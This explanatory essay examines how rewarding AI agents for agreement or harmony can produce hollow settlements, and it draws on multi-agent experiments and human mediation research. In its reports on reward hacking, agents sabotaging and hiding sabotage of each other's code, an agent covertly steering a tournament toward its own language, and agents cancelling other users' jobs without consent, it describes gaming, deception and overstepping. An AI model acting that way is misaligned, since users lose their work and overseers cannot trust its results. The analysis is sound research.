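# Risks of rewarding AI agents for avoiding conflict

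## What a reward for harmony pays for

A harmony reward is any training signal or score that rises when an AI agent agrees, settles, pleases someone or avoids objections, whether or not its designers meant to reward harmony. There are good reasons to want agents to get along, because people now hand tasks to agents that share calendars, budgets and codebases with other people's agents, and users lose work when those agents fight. But a visible quarrel can stop for several reasons, most of which don't involve resolving the disagreement.

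An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, send a message or book an appointment. It works toward a goal over many steps, often without a person checking each one. Developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

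Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model in this way to handle disagreement. Each exercise began with a dilemma, such as a hospital with one ventilator and two critical patients. Two copies of the model argued from opposed roles, where one might want to cut costs and the other to maximise quality. After every turn, a separate language model checked whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, a judge model scored the written solution from 0 to 5 against a set of values the researchers call Collective Agency. If they had not agreed after seven turns, the reward was zero.

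The training then compared eight dialogues about the same dilemma, using the formula

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and made the wording of above-average dialogues more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. Suppose seven of the eight end in plans that score 4 and one ends in deadlock. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so each agreement has an advantage of about +0.38 and the deadlock has one of −2.65. That penalty is the same whether the two sides were stubborn or no acceptable plan existed. Over the training run, the share of test dialogues that reached agreement rose from about 91% to about 97%, and the average number of rounds they needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

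A reward is a proxy for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. When a model raises the reward without doing the intended work, researchers call this reward hacking. Coding problems with no honest solution are a good test for it, because a model can pass them only by cheating. *Section 4a*, a summary of the safety report for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked such problems less often than any of its predecessors. On tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, with prompts that discouraged hacking, its hacking rate was 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Hacking has become rarer, but the incentive for it remains. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that a later model reasoned fairly early in its training about how its outputs would be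 graded, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model may favour appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

Agreement is easier to fake than working code, because a software test at least runs the program, while an agreement consists of words, which a language model can produce at will.

### Conflict and the part of it that shows

Underlying conflict is a real difference in interests, beliefs or instructions between parties, whether or not anyone voices it. In a conflict of interest, one party's gain is another's loss. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a scenario in which agents for four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), but the researchers' jobs need 288 million. In a conflict of belief, the parties may want the same thing but disagree about the facts, as when three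 agents work on one mathematical problem and get different answers. Instructions can conflict even when nobody is competing or mistaken. If three people each tell an agent to rewrite the same program in a different language, the agents cannot all obey.

The right way to resolve a disagreement between agents depends on its source. Splitting the difference is reasonable when they disagree about a budget, but makes no sense when they disagree about the answer to an arithmetic problem. When their instructions conflict, it is often best to go back to the people who gave them. Agreement may also be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes answers that coincide at one moment and may diverge again as the agents keep reasoning. The paper argues that a system can't tell such a coincidence from a stable solution without a formal definition of agreement.

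Visible conflict is the part of the underlying conflict that shows in messages, votes, refusals or actions. Because no one can count the rest, a reward for harmony in practice rewards agents for reducing visible conflict.

### Where harmony rewards occur

Some harmony rewards are explicit, like the zero for deadlock in *Learning to Negotiate*. Other experiments write a bonus for agreement into the rules of a game without training anyone on it. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Hoffmann, 2026), networks of agents choose between two colours and earn a reward only if the whole network chooses the same one, although individual agents earn different amounts from each colour. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), two players describe the same picture for 40 rounds and earn more the more similar their sentences are. The rules state that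 there is no correct answer, so the game rewards only agreement.

A bonus does not guarantee consensus. The six open-source models in Hoffmann's game agreed less often than people do in comparable experiments, and they agreed only when messages reached the whole network. ChatGPT 5.6-sol could reach consensus without any messages.

Companies that sell customer-service agents charge by similar counts. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent resolutions* lists a price of $0.99 per resolution for the company's agent, Fin. A resolution counts if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution", and it includes customers who gave up as well as those whose problem has gone away. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* ties the charge to requests that the agent resolves "without any escalation to a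 human agent", so the vendor earns nothing when the agent passes a hard case to a person. However, Zendesk has a second language model verify each resolution.

Intercom also has a safeguard. It deducts the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation, according to the forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (August 2026). The poster asked about customers who come back some other way, whom this correction would miss. These counts determine what the vendor earns. They become a training signal for the model only if the vendor tunes its agent to raise them, which would be natural for a vendor to do.

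Training can also reward harmony implicitly. Training on users' approval rewards a model for pleasing them, and training on majority votes rewards it for agreeing with the majority, though the designers wanted good answers in both cases.

### How visible conflict can fall

The opening requests from the four researchers' agents show much of what each person needs from the token budget. Nadia needs her jobs as evidence for a launch review on Monday, and she is willing to cut the least informative ones. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and he doesn't mind dropping some. Rosa's jobs can wait until Friday. Suppose a developer gives the group one point for a night that ends with no open objection. Five quite different outcomes would earn the group that point.

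| What happens | What becomes of the underlying conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agents compare needs. Rosa waits, Omar drops his checks, Nadia and Viktor trim their least useful runs. | They resolve it as well as the budget allows. | 1 |
| Viktor's agent withdraws all ten experiments after one refusal. | One side has yielded, and the paper lacks its results. | 1 |
| An agent works out that the plan exceeds the budget and does not mention it. | Doubts stay hidden until the tokens run out. | 1 |
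| No agent contacts another, and each runs its own jobs. | The parties have avoided each other, and unfinished work eats the budget. | 1 |
| The agents agree to use tokens that another team keeps for emergencies. | The cost has moved to outsiders. | 1 |

Agreement is healthy when the parties reach it by pooling their evidence or finding terms that serve their interests, without harming outsiders. Hollow agreement leaves doubts, evidence, interests or harms to others unaddressed. Yielding, which means lowering one's demands or dropping one's position to end a disagreement, can be part of either. Rosa loses nothing by giving way, because Friday suits her, but Viktor loses his experiments when his agent gives way. The two concessions might look much the same in the transcript. Harm to outsiders is even harder to spot from within the group. For example, sellers' agents that settle on a price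 floor get along very well while the sellers' customers pay more.

Examining the same messages more closely does not always help, because they may not show what a user needed or what an agent left out. The training method described above also works only from the rewards. If five dialogues earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so training does not favor the one in which the parties solved their problem. The ending the model already produces most often gets the most reinforcement, and that would be conceding for a system that concedes more easily than it works out a trade.

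In *Learning to Negotiate*, faster agreement did not always mean better solutions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained one model through negotiation and another on the same values using open-ended questions, without negotiation. After training, the first settled test dilemmas in 1.64 rounds and the second in 1.67, compared with 2.07 for the untrained model. A separate judge model compared how well the solutions resolved the conflict. It rated the negotiation-trained model's solutions better than the untrained model's 63% of the time, but the other trained model's only 42% of the time. The researchers describe many of that model's solutions as true to the values but impractical. They also acknowledge that faster convergence "may indicate premature compromise" even in the model that did better. The quality comparison relied on a language model's judgment, and the researchers did not measure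 how well the final plans served each side's objective.

### The case for harmony

Open conflict between agents is still harmful, and the best evidence of that harm comes from the "turf war" experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), to rewrite one shared Python program, each in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours, in 120 episodes per model.

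Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the others' edits as deliberate obstruction. The agents sabotaged one another's work with growing aggression, protected their own, and in some cases disguised what they were doing. The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out of the shared machine;
- passivity, in which all agents but one refused to take further part;
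- truce, in which all of them agreed to a resolution;
- no settlement within the four hours.

Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). A reader's commentary, *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 next for truces, ahead of some more capable models. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. Anyone who runs a shared system would want that behaviour, so a reward that produced it would be useful.

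The same experiment shows why it matters what the reward counts. Force and passivity also end fighting, so a score that checked only whether the agents were still fighting at the end would have given a lockout the same credit as a truce. Truces can also differ in who makes the decision. In some Mythos 5 groups, the truce was a tournament in which each agent's version of the program competed on performance and the winner kept the codebase. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned what their own users had asked for. The people who gave the instructions would have kept the choice if the agents had referred the clash to a human.

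Anthropic also did not vary any reward in this experiment. It compared finished models, which differ in many ways at once. A LessWrong post with the same title as the study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether Mythos 5's truces emerged on their own or came from training for cooperation. Its author guesses that they came from deliberate training.

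*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward for harmony. It trained a small model to hold simulated conversations in which each party has a private goal, and rewarded individual remarks for advancing the goal, maintaining the relationship or seeking knowledge. Before this training, the model scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goals on a set of hard scenarios. Rewarding only the relationship raised that to 7.24, about the same as rewarding the goal itself (7.21), and combining all three rewards raised it to 7.81. An agent could therefore learn to get along without sacrificing its own goals, at least in these conversations.

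The gain held up across five judge models and five conversation partners, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the model was not gaming its judge. Human raters also gave higher scores when the relationship and knowledge rewards were added to the goal reward, but the advantage was much smaller. They scored the model with the combined reward at 5.89 and the one with the goal reward alone at 5.80, a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.60 in the main judge model's scores.

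### Quiet without coordination

Agents can fail each other without fighting openly. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator for all users. With the shared token budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, averaged over scenarios of different sizes, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

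Much of this failure was inaction. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took some action during the night. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. When twelve of a team's sixteen agents never act, there is very little visible conflict to score.

The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. This is a correlation, and it depends on a Claude model's judgement of what counted as consent, which the researchers did not check against human judgements. Users also have good reason to object when a stranger's agent cancels their work. Still, a plain penalty on interference would have favoured episodes in which the group usually achieved less. A more promising remedy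 was to have a lead agent with no jobs of its own decide who goes without. Teams with such a lead beat leaderless teams at every size, and one version of the lead's instructions described giving a user nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome".

The clinic scenarios in *Worse Together* are closer to everyday conflict avoidance. The calendar is full, so an agent can get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving someone's routine appointment and rebooking it, which the agents often did not do. Among urgent patients not booked in time when the relevant facts arrived over several calls, 78% of those handled by Sonnet 5 teams received an alternative such as a place on a waitlist or self-care advice, and 57% of those handled by Opus 5 teams received an appointment on a later day. Routine patients kept their slots and nobody had to be told that an appointment had moved, but the urgent patients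 were not seen in time. The researchers then told the agents not to pass urgent patients off to alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. The experiment did not reward agents for leaving the calendar undisturbed, so it shows the pattern but not that a harmony reward causes it.

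Some agreements on group orders and bookings were hollow simply because the agent finalising them had not seen a user's request. One user in each group made a specific request, in some scenarios for a safety reason such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94–99% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised it, but the message had entered that agent's working context by then in only 47–67%. An order that missed the request would still have looked normal to the delivery service. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% for simply running them again.

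The clearest case of peace through avoidance comes from another experiment in the Anthropic study. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. Programmers propose changes to a repository through pull requests, and a change that clashes with someone else's cannot merge until somebody resolves the clash. The share of pull requests that merge is therefore a fair measure of visible conflict. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly on this measure. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them, often abandoning those that clashed.

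Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes. By merge rate they had solved the problem, but Anthropic puts "solved" in quotation marks because a second measure, code sharing, shows how they did it. Code sharing measures how much of the files an agent works on was written by other agents, with more weight on the files the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* explains that this weighting keeps a few tiny edits to other agents' files from counting as collaboration. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent scored low because it kept to its own files, where other agents' changes couldn't conflict with its own.

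Dividing up the work is often good engineering, but the games can't show whether it was wise in this case, because every swarm produced a bad one. Keeping apart works only while the task lets each agent work on a separate part, and the three agents in the turf war had to share one program. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its pull requests while doing a relatively large share of its work in files that other agents had helped to write. A reward based on merge rate would have rewarded it no more than the models that kept to themselves.

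## Settlement rates and lasting settlements in mediation

Human mediation programmes have worked with a harmony reward for decades, in the form of the settlement rate (the share of cases that end in agreement). Researchers have also followed up with the people involved months or years later, which makes it possible to check whether reaching agreement predicts what happens afterwards.

A mediator is an impartial person who helps people in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement. Unlike a judge, the mediator can't impose an outcome. In a typical session, the mediator hears each side's account, asks what each side needs and would accept, and helps them write down any terms they agree on. Some mediators also meet with each side privately, which is called caucusing.

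Programmes count settlements partly because courts want fewer trials and partly because settlements are easy to count. The parties sign a form the same day, whereas finding out whether the terms held takes months of phone calls. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, reports that many assessments of court programmes treat settlement rates and avoided trials as the main goals. (ADR stands for alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation.) A Maryland Judiciary flyer promotes mediation to landlords and tenants by citing participants' high satisfaction and the 81% who reached agreement. Research also tends to measure settlement more than later outcomes. Department of Justice Canada's meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, draws on 20 estimates of mediation's effect on settlement rates, but only five for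 compliance and one for long-term satisfaction.

### Success on the day and success later

In *Long-Term Success in Mediation* (1993), Dean Pruitt and colleagues tested whether short-term success in mediation was linked to long-term success. They observed 73 cases at a community centre in Buffalo, New York, each with a single session of about 75 minutes. They interviewed both sides straight afterwards and again by telephone four to eight months later. Short-term success meant reaching agreement, achieving one's goals and feeling satisfied. Long-term success meant that the other side had complied, relations were good and no new problems had come up. The researchers found no correlation between the two.

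The Resolution Systems Institute, a US non-profit that summarises research on court mediation, reports that the parties reached agreement in 63 of the 73 cases (86%). At the follow-up, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents said the other side had kept to the agreement. About three-quarters reported no new problems, but as many people called the relationship unpleasant as called it pleasant.

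Clear and feasible terms did not predict long-term success either. This is a problem for any scheme that scores the written plan, as the judge model does in *Learning to Negotiate*. The better predictors were whether the parties had worked on the problem together and whether they thought the procedure was fair. *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, which also covered 73 hearings in New York State, found that joint problem solving raised the chance of short-term success too, while hostile behaviour lowered it.

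Only ten of the Buffalo cases ended without agreement, so the study can't show much about whether agreeing is better than not agreeing. The cases are more useful for comparing agreements with each other, and the parties' satisfaction on the day was a poor predictor of how well an agreement turned out later.

The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) found a more even split, with agreement in 57 of 116 cases. The parties in these small civil cases, most of them about contracts, had accepted an offer of mediation on the day of their trial. In a minority of cases, they were offered a settlement conference instead, where the person in charge may recommend terms. Observers sat in on each session and classified what the mediators and the parties said. The researchers surveyed 269 participants before and after the sessions, reached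 114 of them by telephone about four months later, and searched the court records after a year.

Right after the session, people who had reached agreement were more satisfied and felt less powerless than those who had not. They were also more likely to say that the two sides had understood each other and that the other side had taken responsibility. At the follow-up, agreement had no significant effect on any measured outcome. The estimated effect of agreement on a combined score for how well the outcome was working was 0.47 on the day and 0.04 later, although the two scores combine somewhat different questions. The follow-up sample was smaller, and the margin of error around the later figure runs from about −0.4 to just under 0.5. The benefit may have vanished, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

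The mediators' methods had more distinct effects. The table shows the outcomes associated with heavier use of each method, after adjustment for the parties' attitudes, their behaviour in the session and whether anyone had called the police. "None" means no statistically significant effect.

| Method | Reaching agreement | Ratings on the day | Ratings months later | Returns to court within a year |
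|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the parties for their own solutions | More likely | More mutual understanding, less sense of pressure | More people had changed their approach to conflict | Fewer |
| Offering the mediator's opinions and solutions | None | None | Less satisfaction with the outcome, less change in approach | None |
| Time in separate sessions | None | More sense of pressure and powerlessness, less satisfaction | Less regard for the other side, less belief that talking helps | More |
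| Reflecting back emotions and interests | None | More belief that talking helps | None | None |

Asking the parties for their own solutions was the only method associated with more agreements, so a programme that looked only at its settlement rate would have identified the best method. But it would have had no reason to discourage mediators from proposing solutions themselves or from meeting the parties separately, in caucus. By the study's estimate, spending an extra 10% of the session in caucus multiplied the odds of a return to court by about 1.8.

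Mediators may separate people because talks are going badly, so some of that effect could come from the disputes, even after the adjustments. The effect also may not carry over to other kinds of cases. The Resolution Systems Institute reports that in Maryland child custody mediation, parents who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to feel that the mediator respected them and stayed neutral.

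### Returns to court

The Maryland report's recommendations do not fit well with its null result. They list as an important benefit that people who reach agreement in mediation are "less likely to return to court for an enforcement action", but the report's own analysis of returns does not establish this. It scores agreement as none, partial or full, and each step up cut the estimated odds of a return by about 55%. That would be a large benefit, but it was not statistically significant at the usual 95% level (the test statistic was −1.80, and the threshold is ±1.96). The analysis also estimated the effects of 21 factors from only 97 cases.

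The claim has firmer support in a companion report, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016). Its researchers compared mediated cases with similar cases from the same courts on days when no mediator was available. Using the same comparison, Charkoudian and colleagues predicted that cases settled by agreement in mediation had a 21% chance of returning to court within a year, compared with 42% for all other cases.

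The two reports use different comparison groups. The one with the null result compares people who settled in mediation with people who tried mediation and failed to settle. In the companion report, "all other cases" also includes cases that a judge decided, and 45% of those came back to court, compared with 26% of cases without a verdict. This may partly be because someone who wins a judgment often needs a further court order to collect the money, for example from the other side's wages, and the researchers counted such orders as returns.

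Some parties in the comparison group settled in the hallway without a mediator. Their agreements did not significantly reduce returns, but only 15 of the 189 cases in the analysis were hallway settlements. That is too few to tell their effect apart from that of mediated agreements, so the comparison can't establish that the mediation process is what makes a settlement last.

Taking part in mediation predicted better relations between the parties months later than going through the ordinary court process did. Reaching an agreement in mediation did not predict better relations, but people who reached one were more likely to say that the outcome was working. So a mediated agreement seems to have some lasting value when the alternative is a trial. There is much weaker evidence that it is better than an honest failure to agree.

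Court records also have the weakness of Intercom's assumed resolutions, because they look the same whether the landlord made the promised repairs or the tenant never got them and gave up.

### Agreements that depend on outside pressure

International mediators often have much more power than a volunteer in a courthouse. A government that mediates between two enemies can offer aid or threaten sanctions. Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without peace?* that mediation helps the parties agree on terms in the short run, but can also create artificial incentives to sign. As the mediator's influence fades and their own demands change, the parties may be left with a less durable agreement than they would have reached by themselves. The paper tests this argument using international crises from 1918 to 2001.

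*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared styles of mediation in crises over the same period. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses threats and rewards, did the most to produce formal agreements and end the immediate crisis. Facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did the most to reduce tension afterwards. Mediators who applied the most pressure would therefore have scored best on a count of signed agreements.

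Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, gives Rwanda as an example of the danger. Outside governments pressed hard for the 1993 Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force to guarantee them. Their involvement waned after the signing, and the force arrived late and weaker than expected. Hutu extremists whom the negotiators had excluded then gained the upper hand, and the genocide followed in 1994.

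Pressure can still be worth the risk. The Dayton Accords, which the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke pushed through during a NATO bombing campaign, stopped the killing in Bosnia after gentler efforts had failed. As a rule of thumb, Beardsley suggests reserving strong pressure for stopping mass bloodshed and using less when the main aim is a self-sustaining peace. Where mediators have used pressure, peacekeepers can maintain it after the signing, or political and economic reforms can give the parties their own reasons to keep the peace.

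A mediator may not need the power to enforce a decision. In a mathematical model by Horner, Morelli and Squintani, a mediator prevents conflict as effectively as an arbitrator who has that power, even though the mediator can only propose terms that both sides would keep voluntarily. The mediator does this by managing the information that passes between the two sides.

Researchers still disagree about the extent to which pressure harms peace in the long run. In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) argue that existing theories either do not imply long-term instability or rest on unrealistic assumptions. Part of the dispute is about whether to measure the hazard rate, which is the risk that peace breaks down in a given period among agreements that have lasted until then, or the survival function, which is the share of all agreements still standing at a given date.

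These measures can rank the same agreements differently. Suppose mediators pressure 100 pairs of enemies into agreement, and 100 other pairs agree unaided. In the first five years, 10 of the pressured agreements and 40 of the unaided ones fail. In the next five, 27 of the remaining 90 pressured agreements and 6 of the remaining 60 unaided ones fail. The pressured agreements now have the higher hazard rate, 30% compared with 10%, as expected from Beardsley's argument. Yet after ten years, 63 of them still stand, compared with 54 of the others.

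In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepts that survival functions make the policy trade-off clearer and that light mediation does less for stability than the original analysis suggested, but maintains that looking only at survival misses important tests of the theory, which is about how the risk changes over time.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a mediator's threats and promises expire, while training can leave an agent with a lasting tendency to agree. The agent's user is more like the former combatants. The user has to live with the terms but never had the reason to sign that a harmony reward gives the agent.

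### Which disputes reach a mediator

Mediated and unmediated disputes may differ from the start. The Resolution Systems Institute summarises a study of one court in Georgia where 11.2% of mediated cases went to trial, compared with 5.4% of unmediated cases. Mediation might have made those disputes worse, or judges might have sent the disputes that were hardest to settle to mediation.

Gartner and Bercovitch (2006), in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, argue that this selection effect is strong in international conflict. In their view, mediators get the hard cases, whose settlements tend to be short-lived whoever arranges them, but mediation itself helps to resolve the underlying issues. In data on more than 1,400 settlements, they found that mediated agreements were more likely to be short-lived, except those involving parties other than states. If they are right, a mediator with a poor record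 of lasting settlements could still be doing good work on difficult disputes.

Selection can also make mediators look more effective than they are. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, found that mediation was more likely where the bargaining problems were manageable enough that success was likely, or where the parties had devious reasons to accept it, such as stalling. Beardsley's example of a manageable dispute is the one between Israel and Egypt that led to the Camp David agreement of 1978. Egypt's president had already signalled a willingness to make peace by visiting Jerusalem the year before, though many people credit the agreement to President Carter's mediation.

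Statistical models can adjust for these differences only as far as researchers can measure them. Rohner's review of research on armed conflict concludes that a causal effect of mediation has been hard to establish. Random assignment handles the problem better, and it is possible in family disputes. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports on parents whom researchers had randomly assigned to mediate or litigate. Twelve years later, non-resident parents who had mediated saw their children more and had more influence on their upbringing than those who had litigated, without more conflict between the parents.

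That is strong evidence that mediation can do lasting good. However, it shows the effect of offering mediation rather than of reaching a settlement, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to agree. The parents who settle may be the ones who would have got along anyway, and the same may be true of the parties who settled in Buffalo and Maryland.

### Objections to settlement itself

The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that even a settlement that lasts may be unjust. A poor plaintiff may accept less than the law would award because the rent is due and a trial is expensive. A private settlement also deprives the public of a court's ruling on what the law requires. The anthropologist Laura Nader argued that institutions can use harmony to silence people, for example by treating a claim about rights as a failure of communication. In both accounts, visible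 conflict falls because someone with a valid claim has dropped it.

One of the Maryland findings fits Nader's concern. Defendants were more likely than plaintiffs to say they could express themselves in mediation, and plaintiffs were somewhat more likely to say this about court than about mediation. Charkoudian and colleagues suggest this is because plaintiffs had come prepared to argue their case to a judge. The finding doesn't show that any plaintiffs gave up a good claim.

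Defenders of settlement, such as the legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow, reply that the critics compare real settlements with ideal trials. Wealthy parties have advantages in court too, and a dispute belongs first to the people having it, who may want something a judge can't order. In Maryland's small-claims cases, for instance, a mediated agreement can include a payment plan, which the court cannot award. This is a good defence of settlements that the parties chose freely and with knowledge of their rights, but a settlement rate also includes settlements that parties did not choose freely or accepted without knowing their rights.

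### AI mediators and endorsement

In a 2024 *Science* paper, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they built to aim directly at group members' endorsement. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a contested political question. A language model drafted several statements of the group's common ground, and another model, trained on people's ratings, predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predicted rankings to simulate an election and choose a statement. Members then critiqued the winning statement, and the system used their critiques to revise it.

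Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The language model behind it dates from 2022, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well current models mediate. The choice of training target is still relevant, because a developer with people's ratings can train a newer model on them in the same way.

That target risks making the system write for the majority. The critique round gave dissenters a second chance to influence the text. When the researchers analyzed the wording, they found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. This is better than ignoring the minority, but a statement can acknowledge an objection without changing what the group proposes to do, and the objectors may endorse it because they are glad to see their point included.

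The Habermas Machine also did not check facts, so a group could endorse a statement that rested on a shared mistake. People endorsed the statement when they read it, the same stage at which the Maryland participants who had settled rated mediation most highly. In *Learning to Negotiate*, a model graded the plans, so the score depended even less on the people who would have to live with an agreement.

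## Yielding and appeasement in negotiation

An agent negotiating without a mediator can almost always get an agreement by giving the other side what it wants. This ends the dispute, but the concessions hurt the agent's user, and both sides often get less than they would have from a better deal.

### Concern for one's own outcome and for the other side's

Dean Pruitt, who led the Buffalo mediation study, and Jeffrey Rubin set out the dual concern model of conflict in 1986. It predicts how people negotiate from how much they care about their own outcome and how much they care about the other side's:

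- People who care about both try to find terms that give each side what it needs most.
- People who care only about their own outcome press the other side to give in.
- People who care only about the other side's outcome yield.
- People who care about neither do nothing and let the dispute drift.

Rewarding an agent for reaching agreements, whatever their terms, gives it no incentive to seek good terms for either side. Doing nothing earns no reward, so yielding is the easiest way for the agent to earn one.

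This example shows what users can lose when agents yield quickly. Agents A and B are negotiating two issues for their users. Winning issue X is worth 10 to A's user and 2 to B's, while winning issue Y is worth 2 to A's user and 10 to B's.

| Settlement | A's user gets | B's user gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents split both issues evenly | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A takes X and B takes Y | 10 | 10 | 20 |
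| A yields on both | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each of these settlements counts as one agreement. The trade, which negotiation researchers call logrolling, creates 8 more points of value than either alternative. But the even split looks just as fair as the trade. B's user also does slightly better when A gives in than when the agents trade, so B has no reason to point out what A has missed.

A's refusal to give up X can also show B that X matters to A. If A drops both issues at the first objection, the agents may never learn that their priorities differ. Two agents that are eager to please can do even worse. If A gives up X as a friendly gesture and B gives up Y in return, each user gets only 2.

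Experiments with people support the idea that concern for the other side works better when negotiators are also reluctant to concede. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies that compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic ones. The prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and achieved higher joint outcomes, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. This fits the example above, in which B's concern for A does little good if A never holds out for anything. It also suggests that users should give a firm minimum to an agent trained to be considerate.

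A friendly setting can have the same effect as a friendly negotiator. In an experiment published by Jared Curhan and colleagues in 2008, pairs of strangers negotiated the terms of a job within a fictional company. Some read that the company was egalitarian and others that it was hierarchical. The pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but came away with better relationships. A score based on how the two sides felt about each other would therefore have been higher for the pairs that left more value unclaimed. *Negotiators who give too much* (Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan, 2008) links such economic costs to anxiety about relationships and to "unmitigated communion", which is concern for others without a balancing concern for oneself.

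However, good relationships can be worth money. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the negotiation researcher Maurice Schweitzer describes work with Einav Hart on what they call the economic relevance of relational outcomes. Someone who buys a used car from a stranger may never see the seller again, so bargaining hard does the buyer little harm. An employer who bargains hard with a new recruit over salary and benefits then has to rely on that person to take on extra work or train a colleague. Hart and Schweitzer extended the usual negotiation experiment with a second stage in which the two sides worked together after the deal. Negotiators who had damaged the relationship ended up worse off economically, even when their terms were favourable. Schweitzer adds that reputation ratings on services such as Uber and Airbnb make relationships matter even between people who will not meet again.

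This is a good reason for an agent to be generous with a caterer or a new employee, but it does not justify rewarding generosity everywhere. The user benefits only if the relationship brings them more than they gave up. In the example with two issues, moving from the trade to full surrender means A's user loses 10 while B's user gains only 2. The trade would probably have preserved most of the goodwill.

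### Appeasement and the Hawk–Dove game

Goodwill is beneficial only when the other side returns it. Appeasement, which means yielding to a demanding party to keep the peace, may teach that party to demand more. The Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to study animals competing for a resource, is a simple model of when demanding behaviour is advantageous.

Two players want the same prize, worth 4 points. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares it with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured and losing 10 points, so each earns (4 − 10) / 2 = −3 points on average.

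| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 from each meeting, while the Doves earn 2 from each other. If players copy whatever earns more, Hawks multiply until they meet each other often enough to lose their advantage. When the share of Hawks is *p*, a Hawk earns 4 − 7*p* on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, which is the stable share. Players then average 1.2, less than the 2 they would earn if all were Doves.

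If a marketplace fines every agent 5 for taking part in a fight, two Hawks that meet each earn −8 instead of −3, and the stable share of Hawks falls to 0.2. Fights then make up 4% of meetings, down from 16%, and everyone earns 1.6 on average, even after the fines. A penalty on fighting can therefore make the whole population better off.

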